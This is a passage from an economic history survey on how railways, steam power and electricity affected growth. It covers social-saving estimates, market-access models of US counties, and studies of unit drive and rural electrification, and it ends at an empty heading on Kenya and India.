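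The high estimates are also the least certain, because they depend on prices that carriers charged decades earlier. Mexican highway officials reported freight rates for 1878–79 of 0.058 to 0.221 pesos per ton-kilometre, with an average of 0.152. Coatsworth used 0.10 to avoid exaggerating the value of railways. Using the average would have raised the estimated saving by more than half, close to the higher figure in the table. The strict formula also prices the freight of 1910 as if Mexico had enough roads to carry it. Coatsworth crudely estimated that this would have required about 250,000 kilometres of highway, when the country's railways were only about 20,000 kilometres long.

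For Brazil, the choice of price index changes the estimate by a factor of two, because Summerhill had to convert old road charges into 1913 money. His lower figure, 18%, is the better estimate and the one Bogart and colleagues use, because the index behind the higher figure shows implausibly fast inflation compared with every other index available.

The Indian estimate is even more sensitive. The economist Dave Donaldson inferred transport costs from differences in salt prices between places, and found that roads cost 4.5 times as much as rail and rivers three times as much. With his ratios and the same shares of road and water traffic, the alternative costs 3.8 times as much as rail instead of 13.3, and the saving falls from 22.9% of GDP to about 5%. Bogart and colleagues think this estimate is too low, because it would mean that India's roads before the railways were much more efficient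 than other countries' roads. In the published version of their study, *The growth contribution of colonial Indian railways in comparative perspective* (2024), they add that railways often charged different rates for salt and for grain, which made up much more of their traffic. These are good reasons to prefer recorded freight rates. But the recorded rates are more than fifty years older than the traffic they are used to price, and an error in adjusting them for inflation would carry through to the result, as it did in Brazil.

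The next-best alternative for poor passengers was to walk. The average Mexican rail journey in 1910 was 67 kilometres. Coatsworth valued second-class passengers' time at a railway worker's average wage and found that this journey cost 1.63 pesos by train, including the time, and 2.41 pesos on foot. At the minimum agricultural wage, walking would have cost only 0.60 pesos, and most Mexicans would have had to work more days to buy the ticket than the walk would have taken.

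Bogart and colleagues also assumed that India's third-class passengers, who made up more than 90% of the total, would have walked. When they assumed instead that these passengers would have paid half the old second-class fare, the saving on all passenger travel rose from 3.1% to 25.4% of GDP. They consider the second assumption unlikely because travelling ten kilometres at that price would have cost a passenger more than three days' wages.

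### Low figures

Leunig finds the low figures for Russia, Colombia and China puzzling at first, since one might expect poor countries to resemble Mexico and Brazil. He suggests that these countries may have built too few railways, or may have had good rivers, canals and coastal shipping, or flat land that made wagons cheap. Their railways may have been slow or badly run, or their governments may have restricted trade. He has not tested these explanations.

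Estimates of what railways saved are low for both Uruguay and Colombia, but for different reasons. In 1912 Uruguay had about 135 kilometres of railway for every 10,000 square kilometres of land, one of the densest networks in Latin America. Its railways saved little partly because the country had rivers and easy terrain, so people could have managed fairly well without them. Colombia had only about 10 kilometres of railway for the same area, and most of the country was already managing without railways. Herranz-Loncán attributes its low saving largely to the small network and light traffic.

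Social saving measures what a country would lose if it gave up the railways it had. It leaves out what the country was losing because it had not built more, which matters when such figures are used to estimate the cost of missing a technology. Suppose a country's railways earn only 0.1% of GDP from freight and the old transport costs six times as much. Its social saving is 0.5% of GDP, the same as China's in 1933, although every ton that switches to rail saves five sixths of its transport cost. Railways in China or Russia could therefore have been very valuable wherever they ran, even if the country's social saving was low.

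Leunig proposes that researchers also publish the saving per mile of track or per ton-mile of freight. Herranz-Loncán's data allow this calculation for some countries. Railways saved about £0.022 per ton-kilometre in Mexico, £0.011 in Argentina and £0.009 in Uruguay. Uruguay's saving per ton-kilometre was close to Argentina's, but its saving as a share of GDP was less than a fifth as large. Much of this difference arose because Argentina's railways carried more than four times as much freight per person.

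### Comparing countries

Leunig thinks nobody should use the published figures to rank countries. When he wrote in 2010, no researcher had estimated the saving for more than one country, and each had made different assumptions. Some estimates took years of work, while others seem to be rough calculations. Fogel and Fishlow reached different estimates for the same country, and even one scholar's estimates can differ. The table's two figures for Spain in 1878, 4.4% and 7.5%, both come from Herranz-Loncán's work.

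The dates also differ, from Belgium in 1846 to China in 1933. Savings usually grow as a network spreads, and both versions of the Spanish estimate rise substantially between 1878 and 1912. If railways were worth 5% of GDP to one country in 1860 and 7% to another in 1880, we cannot tell where they mattered more. Leunig suggests that researchers could have agreed to measure every country fifty years after its first railway opened, or once it had built three quarters of its track, but they never did. He does accept a comparison of Mexico in 1910 with Brazil in 1913, because the dates are close and both countries have been studied carefully.

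*The Contribution of Railways to Economic Growth in Latin America before 1914*, an earlier version of Herranz-Loncán's work, gives the gap between social saving and consumer surplus as a further reason for caution. This gap changes the order of the countries in Bogart and colleagues' figures. India ranks second of the six economies by social saving but fourth by consumer surplus. Relative to GDP, its railways were worth almost twice as much as the Cape Colony's by the first measure, but the two countries' railways were worth nearly the same by the second. The difference arises mainly because India's old transport was the most expensive of the six relative to rail.

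Even if estimates of 5% for one country and 10% for another were perfectly comparable, we could not tell from them why railways were worth more in the second. It might have had more track, worse canals, or regions with more to trade because their climates differed more.

The historian Gerben Bakker avoided many of these problems in a study of cinema. He estimated the social saving in three countries for 1938, using the same method and assumptions and taking live entertainment as the alternative. The saving was 2.3% of GDP in the United States, 1.37% in France and 0.32% in Britain. Because Bakker had made all three estimates in the same way, Leunig could look for the causes of the differences in the countries themselves.

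In France, cinema was about as cheap relative to live shows as in the United States, but live shows kept a much larger share of the market. Leunig thinks language is a likely reason, since most films were in English and French performers worked in French. Bakker attributed the whole gap in cinema spending between France and the United States to taste. He attributed 60% of the gap in consumption between Britain and the United States to relative prices and 40% to taste. British theatres and music halls were much cheaper than American ones, so British audiences saved less than American audiences by going to the cinema instead.

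## Estimating railway effects from trade between places

Social savings measure how much railways cut the cost of moving goods. David (1969), in *Transport innovation and economic growth*, objected that cheaper transport can also cut the cost of making goods. Suppose a plough works spends $10,000 a year on its foundry, plus $5 in wages and materials on each plough. If high freight charges limit it to 2,000 customers a year, a plough costs $10 to make. If a railway brings it 10,000 customers, a plough costs $6. The social saving includes what those customers save on freight but leaves out the $4 fall in the cost of making each plough.

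The objection also weakens Fogel's claim that his estimate was an upper bound. Fogel reasoned that Americans without railways could have gone on shipping the same goods by boat and wagon, and would have changed what they shipped only if doing so was cheaper. But a farmer who stops buying from a distant factory because of the freight charge considers only his own costs. The factory then has fewer sales to cover the cost of its foundry, so its other customers have to pay more, and the country can lose more than the freight cost he avoids.

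Fogel replied in 1979 that such gains were too small to matter, using Bessemer steel as his test case. Evidence from one industry could not show whether this was true of the whole economy. Economists have since estimated how much more farms and factories produced in the places that railways reached.

### Counties with and without track

The simplest test is to compare counties that got a railway with counties that did not. Railway companies preferred to build where they expected business, so the counties with track might have grown faster without it. The comparison would be misleading even if the companies had chosen their routes at random.

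A railway affects counties it never enters. Farmers 20 miles from a new station in the next county can sell their wheat there, while merchants in a river town may lose customers who used to have nowhere else to buy. Counties without track therefore do not show what counties with track would have been like without railways.

An economist also cannot add up regional differences to get a national total. Suppose two counties have 1,000 workers each, and a railway to one of them draws in 100 workers from the other. The county with the railway ends up with 22% more workers than its neighbour, although the country has no more workers than before. If the railway instead made people in both counties 10% richer, the comparison would show no effect. Comparisons of places that got electricity at different times have the same problem.

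### Market access

Donaldson and Hornbeck (2012), in *Railroads and American Economic Growth*, a draft of an article they published in 2016, dealt with the counties that have no track by calculating every county's market access. This is a place's nearness to all its trading partners, each weighted by size and discounted by the cost of reaching it:

market access of a county = the sum, over all other counties, of *L* ÷ *τ*^*θ*

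Here *L* is the other county's population. The trade cost *τ* is 1 plus the ratio of the freight charge per ton between the two counties to the average price of a ton of goods, so if freight costs $20 a ton and the goods are worth $40 a ton, *τ* is 1.5. The trade elasticity *θ* determines how quickly trade shrinks as freight costs rise.

Take three counties, with goods worth $40 a ton and *θ* equal to 3. County A has 10,000 people, B has 20,000 and C has 50,000. A wagon carries a ton from A to B for $20 and from B to C for $40, so the trip from A to C costs $60. A's market access is then 20,000 ÷ 1.5³ + 50,000 ÷ 2.5³, or 9,126.

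Now a company builds a railway from B to C that carries a ton for $2. Goods from A can go by wagon to B and then by train to C, which lowers the cost to $22 a ton. A's market access becomes 20,000 ÷ 1.5³ + 50,000 ÷ 1.55³, or 19,353.

| County | Has track? | Market access before | Market access after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | 9,126 | 19,353 | 2.1 |
| B | Yes | 9,213 | 46,155 | 5.0 |
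| C | Yes | 3,140 | 19,962 | 6.4 |

County A has no track, but its market access more than doubles. If land values rise with the square root of market access, the railway raises them by 46% in A and 124% in B. A researcher who used A to show what would have happened in B without the railway would estimate B's gain at only 54%.

The formula is a simplification. In the full model, a county's people count for less as customers if they can easily buy elsewhere. A would gain a little less than the table shows, because people in B can now buy from C.

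### Farmland without railways

Donaldson and Hornbeck mapped the railways and waterways of the United States and calculated the cheapest freight route between every pair of counties. They set the rate per ton-mile at 0.63 cents by rail, 0.49 by water and 23.1 by wagon, plus 50 cents a ton each time the cargo changed vehicles. A mile by wagon cost as much as about 37 miles by rail, so a county's market access depended mostly on how far its goods had to go by wagon.

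They then compared how much each county's market access grew between 1870 and 1890 with how much its farmland rose in value. The comparison was between counties in the same state and allowed for growth that varied with latitude and longitude. Much of the change in a county's market access had little to do with its own prospects, because a new line in Ohio could improve access for a county in Iowa that had built nothing.

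They used land values because, in their model, workers and capital can move but land cannot. Workers move until real wages are the same everywhere, and capital moves until it earns the same return everywhere. When a county's market access improves, people compete for its land until the owners have captured the whole gain, so the price of farmland measures how much the railways were worth.

To estimate that value for 1890, Donaldson and Hornbeck removed every railway from the network and recalculated each county's market access with only waterways and wagons. In this calculation, the total value of American farmland fell by 60%. They converted the fall into a yearly loss using a return of 8%, roughly the average mortgage rate of the time, so a $1,000 fall in a farm's value counts as a loss of $80 a year. The total yearly loss came to 3.2% of GNP, or about $385 million.

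A 60% fall in land values reduces GNP by so little because income from farmland was a small part of the economy. If 60% of the land's value was worth 3.2% of GNP a year, all of it was worth about 5.3%, so an estimate that counts only railways' gains to farmland cannot exceed about 5.3% of GNP.

The conversion into GNP is also less certain than the fall in land values. In their 2012 draft, Donaldson and Hornbeck estimated that land values would fall by 73% and the loss would be 6.3% of GNP. Those figures imply that all farmland was worth 8.6% of GNP a year, instead of the 5.3% implied by the published estimates. If they had kept the draft's conversion, a 60% fall would have come to about 5.2% of GNP, so most of the revision to the GNP loss came from how they valued the land.

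In the draft, Fogel's hypothetical canals made up for only 8% of the loss. The published article also concluded that neither canals nor better country roads would have helped much. Fogel thought that canals and better roads together would cut his adjusted estimate for trade within regions by about half. David pointed out that Fogel's figures implied a return of more than 50% a year on the money spent digging the canals, which is very high for a canal.

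### Factories that were too small

Donaldson and Hornbeck, like Fogel, assumed that firms everywhere were already using the right amounts of labour, capital and materials, so that the last dollar a firm spent on them added one dollar to the value of its output. Hornbeck and Rotemberg (2024) questioned this assumption in *Growth Off the Rails*.

Hornbeck and Rotemberg collected figures on sales, wages, materials and capital from the US Census of Manufactures for 1860, 1870 and 1880. Their main sample covers 1,802 counties. On average, manufacturers spent about 80 cents on inputs for every dollar of sales. The researchers assumed that doubling all inputs would double output, in which case competition should leave almost no gap between spending and sales. They took the gap as a sign that something was keeping firms too small. Some firms may have kept output low to charge high prices, and others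 may have had trouble borrowing. The gaps were often smaller in counties with more nationally chartered banks, which fits the borrowing explanation.

A county in this position gains when its industry grows, even if no factory becomes more efficient. Suppose its factories spend $80 on inputs and sell $100 worth of goods. If better market access lets them do 10% more business, they spend another $8 and sell another $10. The country gains $2 that would not appear in freight costs. David's plough works produces the same kind of gain, since an extra plough costs $5 to make and sells for more, but the argument also applies to firms without economies of scale.

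Hornbeck and Rotemberg call the difference between a county's sales and its input costs its productivity. They compared counties whose market access grew at different rates between 1860 and 1880. An extra 24% of market access (one standard deviation) went with the following extra growth in manufacturing:

| Measure | Extra growth, % |
|---|---|
| Sales | 19.2 |
| Spending on materials | 18.3 |
| Spending on labour | 19.6 |
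| Spending on capital | 15.8 |
| Productivity (sales minus input costs) | 20.4 |

Sales and inputs grew at about the same rate, so factories did not get noticeably more out of each worker or ton of material. Nearly all the gain came from doing more business at the same margin. The result was similar after allowing for railway building within the county, and after fixing every county's population at its 1860 level so that population growth could not raise market access.

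Better market access brought a county more factories, but the average factory did not get bigger. This counts against David's explanation, because we would expect larger factories if economies of scale had been the main source of the gain. David was probably right that the gains went well beyond transport, but the evidence from these counties suggests they had a different cause.

### From counties to the country

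These results only compare counties with one another. To estimate the national effect, Hornbeck and Rotemberg built a model of trade among 2,722 counties, in which workers can move and each county keeps its own gap between spending and sales. They then removed the railways of 1890 from the model.

Most of the result comes from multiplying three numbers. The average gap across the economy was 0.132 of sales. Total sales were 1.6 times GDP, because firms sell materials to one another and GDP counts only the value that each firm adds. Without railways, the average county's inputs would have fallen by about 67%, or 1.11 in logs. The product is a log loss of 0.234, or about 21% of GDP. Another six percentage points come from production moving out of counties with large gaps and into counties with small ones. The total loss is 26.7% of GDP, or $3.2 billion a year.

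Inputs fall so far because this version of the model lets the population shrink. Hornbeck and Rotemberg assumed that immigrants would have come to the United States only while real wages were as high as they actually were in 1890. Under that assumption, the population without railways would have been 66% smaller, between its levels in 1840 and 1870. In another version, they kept the population the same. The loss of productivity is then 5.5% of GDP, but real wages fall by a third.

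They thought the truth lay between these two versions. Without its foreign-born residents and the white American-born children of foreign-born parents, the country would have had a population 33% smaller, productivity 14% lower and real wages 22% lower.

They also tried networks that were out of date or more expensive, which is closer to the situation of a country that gets a technology late or pays too much for it.

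| Transport in 1890 | Loss of productivity if population can shrink, % | Loss of productivity if population is fixed, % | Fall in real wages if population is fixed, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| No railways | 26.7 | 5.5 | 32.7 |
| Only the railways of 1850 | 22.3 | 5.0 | 27.2 |
| Only the railways of 1860 | 15.6 | 4.1 | 18.3 |
| Only the railways of 1870 | 9.9 | 2.7 | 11.4 |
| Only the railways of 1880 | 2.6 | 0.7 | 2.9 |
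| No railways, but Fogel's canals | 23.5 | 4.4 | 29.0 |
| All railways at twice the price | 8.7 | 1.4 | 11.1 |

A railway network ten years out of date would have cost the country about a tenth as much as having no railways, and one twenty years out of date more than a third as much. Doubling the price of rail freight would also have done far less harm than losing the railways. Fogel's canals would have made up for only 12% of the loss.

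If the 26.7% is right, private investors had much less reason to build railways than the country did. Hornbeck and Rotemberg estimate that railways returned 48% a year on their construction cost, counting gains to everyone as well as the railway companies, and that the companies kept only 7% of that return.

### The working paper and the "25% of GDP" figure

Many people know this research from an earlier version, *Railroads, Reallocation, and the Rise of American Manufacturing* (Hornbeck and Rotemberg, 2019), which estimated that GDP would have been 25% lower without railways, or 5.3% lower with a fixed population. ITIF (2020), an American technology policy think tank, reported that GDP would have been 24.8% lower and compared the role of railways with that of broadband.

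The 25% is how much the difference between sales and input costs would have shrunk, as a share of GDP. GDP would have fallen by far more than a quarter, because the population is 68% smaller in the same calculation. Real wages would have stayed the same, so the workers who remained would have been no poorer.

The national figures barely changed between 2019 and 2024, but the estimated effect of an extra standard deviation of market access on a county's productivity rose from 12.9% to 20.4%, and the loss from stopping railway building in 1860 rose from 12% to 15.6%. The national figures could stay nearly the same because Hornbeck and Rotemberg calculated them from the gaps in the census data and a model of trade. They used the county comparisons only to check the model, in which an extra standard deviation of market access raises a county's productivity by 19.7%, close to the 2024 estimate.

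### Why the estimates differ

Hornbeck and Rotemberg compare their results with Fogel's figure of 2.7% of GNP. This matches the sum of his 0.6% for farm trade between regions and his adjusted 2.1% for farm trade within them, so it leaves out all other freight.

| Estimate for 1890 | Population without railways | Real wages without railways | Firms' use of inputs | Yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
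| Fogel, farm goods | Same | Not calculated | Efficient | 2.7% of GNP |
| Donaldson and Hornbeck | 58% smaller | Same | Efficient | 3.2% of GNP, all in land values |
| Hornbeck and Rotemberg, population can shrink | 66% smaller | Same | Too low | 26.7% of GDP, plus 3.5% in land values |
| Hornbeck and Rotemberg, fixed population | Same | 33% lower | Too low | 5.5% of GDP, plus the saving on transport |

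Fogel's answer was similar to Donaldson and Hornbeck's, although their methods were very different. Fogel mostly kept the pattern of trade as it was and added up the extra freight costs. Donaldson and Hornbeck let trade and population adjust. They assume that workers would have lived just as well elsewhere, so landowners bear all the losses. All three assume that firms were already the right size.

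The new census data explain little of the jump from 3.2% to 26.7%. When Hornbeck and Rotemberg used their own model to calculate the loss in land values alone, they got 3.5% of GNP. The trade elasticity also explains little. They estimated it at 3.05, and using Donaldson and Hornbeck's value of 8.22 would have lowered the 26.7% only to 23.6%. Nearly all the difference comes from allowing firms to be too small, since the estimate would have been zero if every firm had been the right size.

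Hornbeck and Rotemberg estimated the size of the gap from data only for manufacturing. They had no detailed figures on what farmers spent, so they assumed that each county's farms had the same gap as its factories. If farming was efficient, the loss falls to 16.5%, so about ten points of the headline figure depend on that assumption.

Even in manufacturing, the census shows only that sales exceeded recorded costs. Some of the difference may have covered costs that the census missed, such as the owner's own work or the risk of lending to a factory, and that part would not be a sign that firms were too small. Hornbeck and Rotemberg tried several corrections for mismeasured labour and capital, which usually made the estimated loss moderately smaller. Their 99% confidence interval, from 24.7% to 26.9%, reflects only chance variation in the census figures, so it greatly understates how wrong the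 estimate could be.

The other big difference, between 26.7% and 5.5%, depends entirely on whether the population is held fixed. In an economy short of workers and materials, a technology produces a much larger gain if it brings in more of them from abroad than if it moves them between counties, because the counties they leave were short of them too. The fixed-population estimate is the better guide for a country that does not expect mass immigration.

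Hornbeck and Rotemberg add that version's 5.5% to Fogel's 2.7%, for a total loss of 8.2%, three times his estimate. But their 5.5% covers the whole economy, while his 2.7% covers only farm goods. With his 4.7% for all freight, the total would be 10.2%, about twice that figure.

Either total is hard to reconcile with a fall of a third in real wages. If workers received about half of national income, their loss alone would be worth about 16% of it. The fall comes from the trade model, in which expensive freight raises the price of everything people buy, and not from firms being too small, since real wages fall by 32.9% even if farming is efficient. The size of the fall therefore depends on how much freight adds to those prices. Real wages fall by 43.5% if the average ton of goods was worth $20, and by 28.6% if it was worth $50, compared with 32.7% at the authors' estimate of $38.70. These wage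 losses suggest that the trade model implies a much larger direct loss from expensive transport than Fogel's 2.7%, and that adding his figure to theirs understates what the model implies for a country that keeps its population.

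## Evidence from steam power and electricity

Economists have valued the railways of more than a dozen countries but have made far fewer estimates for steam engines and electricity. Railways moved goods and people, as canals, carts and coaches had done before them. Steam engines and electric motors had hundreds of uses, so it is harder to work out what people would have used in their place.

### Steam in 1800 and afterwards

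In 1978 the economic historian Nick von Tunzelmann estimated how much more it would have cost to do the work of Britain's steam engines in 1800 with other sources of power. This extra cost, called the social saving, was about 0.2% of GDP, as Leunig reports. About half of it came from James Watt's improvements to earlier engines, so without Watt the country would have been about 0.1% poorer.

Dan Bogart estimated that a turnpike, a road that a local trust maintained out of tolls, raised property income in an English parish by around 20%. A little over half of parishes had one by 1815, so turnpikes raised total property income by about 11%. Property income was about 15% of national income, so the gain was about 1.65% of national income. Taken at face value, the two studies suggest that toll roads were worth eight times as much to the country as the steam engine.

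Part of the gap comes from the method, because Bogart inferred the gain from property incomes, much as Donaldson and Hornbeck did with American farmland. His figure leaves out any gains that travellers and merchants kept, and it may include business that turnpikes drew away from parishes without them. But the dates probably matter more, because Britain had hardly any steam engines in 1800.

| Year | Steam power, thousand horsepower | Water power, thousand horsepower | Yearly cost of one steam horsepower, £ |
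|---|---|---|---|
| 1760 | 5 | 70 | 33.5 |
| 1800 | 35 | 120 | 20.4 |
| 1830 | 160 | 160 | 20.4 |
| 1870 | 2,060 | 230 | 8.0 |
| 1907 | 9,659 | 178 | 4.0 (in 1910) |

The horsepower figures come from the historian John Kanefsky. *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003) combines them with cost estimates for a cotton mill near cheap coal and for a mine pump in 1760.

In 1800 the saving on each unit of steam power and the number of units were both small, because water power was still cheaper for most users. By 1907 Britain had more than 270 times as much steam power, and each unit cost about a fifth as much per year. Waterwheels could have replaced the engines of 1800, but British rivers did not have enough good sites to replace those of 1907, and wind and animals cost considerably more than water. Measuring a technology early therefore makes it look less valuable, because few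 people use it, it has not yet improved much, and the older alternative still has room to expand.

Von Tunzelmann's figure is a good estimate of what Britain would have lost without steam in 1800, but it understates the loss from missing steam altogether, because most of the gain came after 1830.

Crafts estimated those later gains by growth accounting, which also counts the capital that people invested in engines and railways. He multiplied the growth of steam power per worker by the share of national income that the owners of engines earned, then added the gain in TFP, measured by the fall in the cost of steam power. Between 1870 and 1910, for example, the annual cost of a horsepower fell from £7.9 to £4.0 at constant prices. This saved £38 million across 9.659 million horsepower, or 1.8% of GDP, which added about 0.05 percentage points to growth each year.

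| Period | Stationary engines, points of growth a year | Railways, points of growth a year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–30 | 0.02 | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–50 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–70 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

Steam made its largest contribution to growth in output per worker about eighty to a hundred years after Watt's patent of 1769. Early engines worked at low pressure and burned a lot of coal. High-pressure engines became economical in textile mills only after a better boiler was invented in the early 1840s. Over the whole period, engineers cut the coal needed per horsepower by more than 90%.

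The yearly figures add up to about 21 points, so by 1910 steam had raised output per worker by a little over a fifth. More than half of that gain is the return on capital that investors could have put into something else. The TFP part is about 9%, with 5.6 points from railways and 3.5 from stationary engines.

The 9% figure is the better guide to what Britain would have lost without steam. *The Contribution of New Technology to Economic Growth* (Crafts, 2010) uses railways to explain why. People start using a new technology when it costs no more than the old one, so the fall in its cost after that measures how much they save by using it instead. This holds only if the old technology would not have improved and could have expanded to any scale at the same unit cost. Watermills could not have expanded that way, so 9% may be too low for an economy as large as Britain's in 1910.

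Even with the data settled, the estimate depends on the base year. Crafts's figures imply that a horsepower cost about £15.7 in 1850 at constant prices. If we price all the steam power of Edwardian Britain at that cost, as the strict formula requires, stationary engines saved about 5.5% of GDP compared with those of 1850. Adding up his estimates of the savings for 1850–70 and 1870–1910 gives 3%. The strict formula gives a higher figure because it assumes that mills would have used just as much power at four times the price.

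None of these figures includes spillovers. In textiles, where spillovers might be expected, von Tunzelmann found that inventors had designed all the major machines for other forms of power. In *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, Crafts (2001) made the extreme assumption that steam caused all the growth of TFP in cotton from 1830 to 1860, but this added only 0.2 points a year. Spillovers were probably larger later in the century, when engines with better valves gave a smoother flow of power and allowed bigger factories, and when steamships cut the cost of trade. Counting them would make the estimated gains from steam larger and later.

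### Why electricity has no social-saving estimate

No economist seems to have published an estimate of electricity's social saving for a whole economy. Leunig's review of the method covers steam, turnpikes and cinema, and includes his own rough calculations for jet aircraft and the Model T, but it has nothing on electricity.

The formula requires an estimate of what each use of electricity would have cost before. This is possible for lighting, where the alternative was kerosene or gas, but harder for a washing machine. A washing machine saved a farm household about nine hours a week, according to *Short- and Long-Run Impacts of Rural Electrification* (Lewis and Severnini, 2017), and an economist could put a wage on those hours. But Americans spent roughly as much time on housework in 1960 as in 1920, because they used the time they saved to do other things in the home. If washing had still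 taken as long as before, they would have washed fewer clothes, so the strict formula would exaggerate the gain. The formula breaks down completely for radio, because the old cost of an evening's listening would be the fee for hiring a band to play at home, which hardly any listener would have paid.

Factories are a better prospect because steam engines had already driven their machines. The following calculation is only an illustration and rests on several assumptions made for convenience.

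Ristuccia and Solomou report from the British census of production that manufacturers bought 7,100 million kilowatt-hours of electricity in 1935 for £23.6 million, about 0.6% of a national income of roughly £4 billion. The alternative was steam power, which cost cotton mills £4 per horsepower in 1910. A mill running 2,800 hours a year gets about 2,100 kilowatt-hours from each horsepower, so manufacturers would have needed about 3.4 million horsepower to replace this electricity. That would have cost £13.6 million at 1910 prices. Prices in general were roughly 50% higher in 1935, which brings the steam bill to about £20 million.

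By this estimate, steam would have been slightly cheaper than electricity, so the social saving is negative. But the mill was a best case, with a large engine close to cheap coal, and many factories were too small or too far from a coalfield to get steam power as cheaply. If the average factory would have paid three times as much as the mill for steam power, the steam bill rises to £61 million and the social saving is £38 million, or about 0.9% of national income.

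American data give a similar order of magnitude. Crafts's 2001 paper puts the output of electric utilities in the early twentieth century at about 0.9% of GDP. If all their customers, including households, would have paid twice as much for the next-best source of power, the saving would also have been about 0.9% of GDP.

A saving of between nothing and 1% seems far too small for a technology that American and British manufacturers were adopting as fast as they could. Manufacturers who bought electricity could build a different kind of factory. The calculation leaves this out because it assumes that a kilowatt-hour did the same work in a factory whether it came from a steam engine or a power station.

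### The delay before the dynamo raised productivity

In a steam-powered factory, one big engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts ran from the shafts to the machines. The machines had to stand where the belts could reach them, the building had to carry the weight of the shafts, and the whole system had to turn even when only one machine was in use. Many of the first manufacturers to electrify replaced the engine with a large electric motor but kept the shafts, so they saved little besides some coal.

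Engineers later put a separate motor on each machine, an arrangement called unit drive. Manufacturers could then arrange machines in the order of the work and put up lighter, cheaper buildings. Paul David argued in the early 1990s that the need to redesign factories explains why electricity greatly raised American productivity only about forty years after the first commercial power stations opened in the early 1880s. Firms were slow to scrap steam-powered factories that still worked well, and they needed time to learn how to design new ones.

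The acceleration was large when it came. TFP in American manufacturing grew by 0.5% a year from 1899 to 1919 and by 5.3% a year in the 1920s. David and the economic historian Gavin Wright compared industries and found that productivity sped up most in those that took up unit drive fastest. From that pattern they calculated that unit drive accounted for 2.4 of the 5.3 points. Manufacturing was about 30% of the economy, so this is about 0.7 points of national growth a year. Crafts combined it with the other contributions of electricity:

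| Source of growth | 1899–1929, points a year | 1919–29, points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Capital of the power companies | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Electrical equipment in factories | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| TFP in power companies and equipment makers | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Spillover from unit drive | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Total | 0.56 | 0.98 |

The spillover alone is worth about 7% of GDP over the decade, many times the saving on power in the illustration above. It explains much of why manufacturers wanted electricity. If the figure is right, any social saving that covered only the cost of power would leave out most of what electricity was worth to American industry.

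However, the 7% depends on a comparison between industries. The industries that installed unit drive fastest may have had the most new machinery or the best managers. If they would have improved quickly anyway, the estimate is too high. Crafts also assumed that electricity had no spillovers outside manufacturing, although he thought that offices might have reorganised too, in which case the estimate is too low.

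A simpler reason for part of the delay is that a technology accounting for 1% of national income adds only 0.1 percentage points to annual growth, even if its use increases by 10% a year. Crafts concludes that economists should never have expected a general-purpose technology to show up early in national statistics.

David's account is about the United States. Ristuccia and Solomou found that electricity brought no general productivity boost across five countries, which counts against expecting the same sequence everywhere. They also examined census data on 108 British manufacturing industries for 1930 and 1935. Industries that used more electricity per worker did not reliably have faster growth in output per worker; the link was moderate at best and weak on many of their measures.

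It is less clear that this counts against the delay itself. By the mid-1930s, factories in the other four countries used about as much electricity per worker as American ones had in 1920, just before the American surge. They reached that point during a world depression, a few years before a war. David and Wright thought British industry had essentially caught up by the end of the 1930s and had its own surge. Ristuccia and Solomou's figures for electricity use per worker suggest it had not caught up. On either view, a country could have electric power in most of its factories and still be more than a decade behind in electricity use per worker.

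### American factories near cheap power

Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues (2020), in *Powering Up Productivity*, offer another explanation for the delay, which is that electricity may at first have been too expensive for most firms to gain much from it. If so, firms with access to cheap power should have gained early.

Around 1900 engineers could not send power far, so factories near a hydroelectric plant had an advantage. Fiszbein and colleagues collected census figures on 142 industries in 134 US urban areas between 1890 and 1940. They compared industries that had used a lot of energy before electricity arrived with those that had used little, and asked whether the gap between them grew faster within 70 kilometres of a hydroelectric plant.

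Suppose output per worker near a dam rises by 35% in paper mills, which use a lot of power, and by 20% in clothing workshops, which use little. Far from any dam, the figures are 25% and 20%. Paper mills gain 15 points more than clothing workshops near the dam and 5 points more elsewhere, so the estimated effect of cheap electricity is 10 points. The comparison removes the effect of anything that helped every paper mill in the country or every firm in a town, such as a good harbour.

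By 1920, productivity in an energy-intensive industry (one at the 75th percentile) had grown about 10% faster near hydropower, relative to an industry at the 25th percentile. The gains began around 1900, as soon as electricity reached manufacturing, and they lasted. Within ten years, the firms that gained most were also using more capital per worker, employing more low-skilled production workers and fewer craftsmen, and dividing the work among more kinds of job. They reorganised much faster than David's account suggests.

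When Fiszbein and colleagues compared industries without regard to location, they found the familiar long delay in productivity gains. Electricity raised productivity slowly in the country as a whole but quickly where it was cheap. Firms' reluctance to scrap old factories probably still mattered, but it seems to have mattered less where electricity was cheap.

Labour's share of output fell, at least early on. In places where an industry's firms were small, both output and employment grew. Where the firms were large, productivity rose without a significant rise in employment, perhaps because large firms faced less competition and kept the savings as profit.

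This evidence is good on timing but, like the comparisons of counties with and without railways, it cannot give a national total.

### American farms

In 1930, American towns and cities already had electricity, but fewer than 10% of farms did. By 1960, nearly all farms had it. Lewis and Severnini used the uneven spread of the grid to study how getting electricity earlier affected rural counties.

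More than 600 large power plants opened between 1930 and 1960. Companies built them mainly to supply cities, and chose sites with cheap fuel and cooling water. A typical plant produced about ten times as much power as all the surrounding rural customers could have used, so rural demand can hardly have determined its location. Farms near a new plant were more likely to get a connection. Lewis and Severnini therefore compared rural counties that gained a closer plant with those that did not.

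In the short run, farmland and houses became more valuable, and farm employment rose. Local incomes barely changed, and there was little effect on the rest of the local economy.

Lewis and Severnini estimated the value of electricity from land prices and wages together. If electricity makes farms more productive, both rise. If it makes homes more pleasant, land prices rise but wages tend to fall, because people accept lower pay to live there. When it does both, land prices rise and the two effects on wages partly cancel out. This fits what happened, and a researcher who looked only at incomes would have concluded that electricity did little for farmers.

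The average rural household would have paid an estimated 24% of its yearly income for access to electricity. In a 1920s experiment in Minnesota, where eight farms received power and free use of appliances, 70% of the electricity went to lighting, household appliances and pumping water. These benefits barely appear in GDP. The gains exceeded the cost of extending the grid even where there were fewer than four farms per mile of line.

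If farm households earned a tenth of national income, a gain worth 24% of their income would equal 2.4% of national income. That is a large gain from connecting the last part of the population to a technology the rest already had, and it leaves out anything farmers could do with electricity once they had time to adapt.

The long-run results are harder to interpret. By 2000 the counties that got electricity early had 15% more people than similar counties that got it late, although every county had been fully electrified for decades. Early electrification had a lasting effect on where Americans lived, but it did not make the country 15% more populous. Because workers cross county lines more easily than national borders, a country that electrified late would probably lose fewer people to its neighbours than a late county did.

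### Kenya and India

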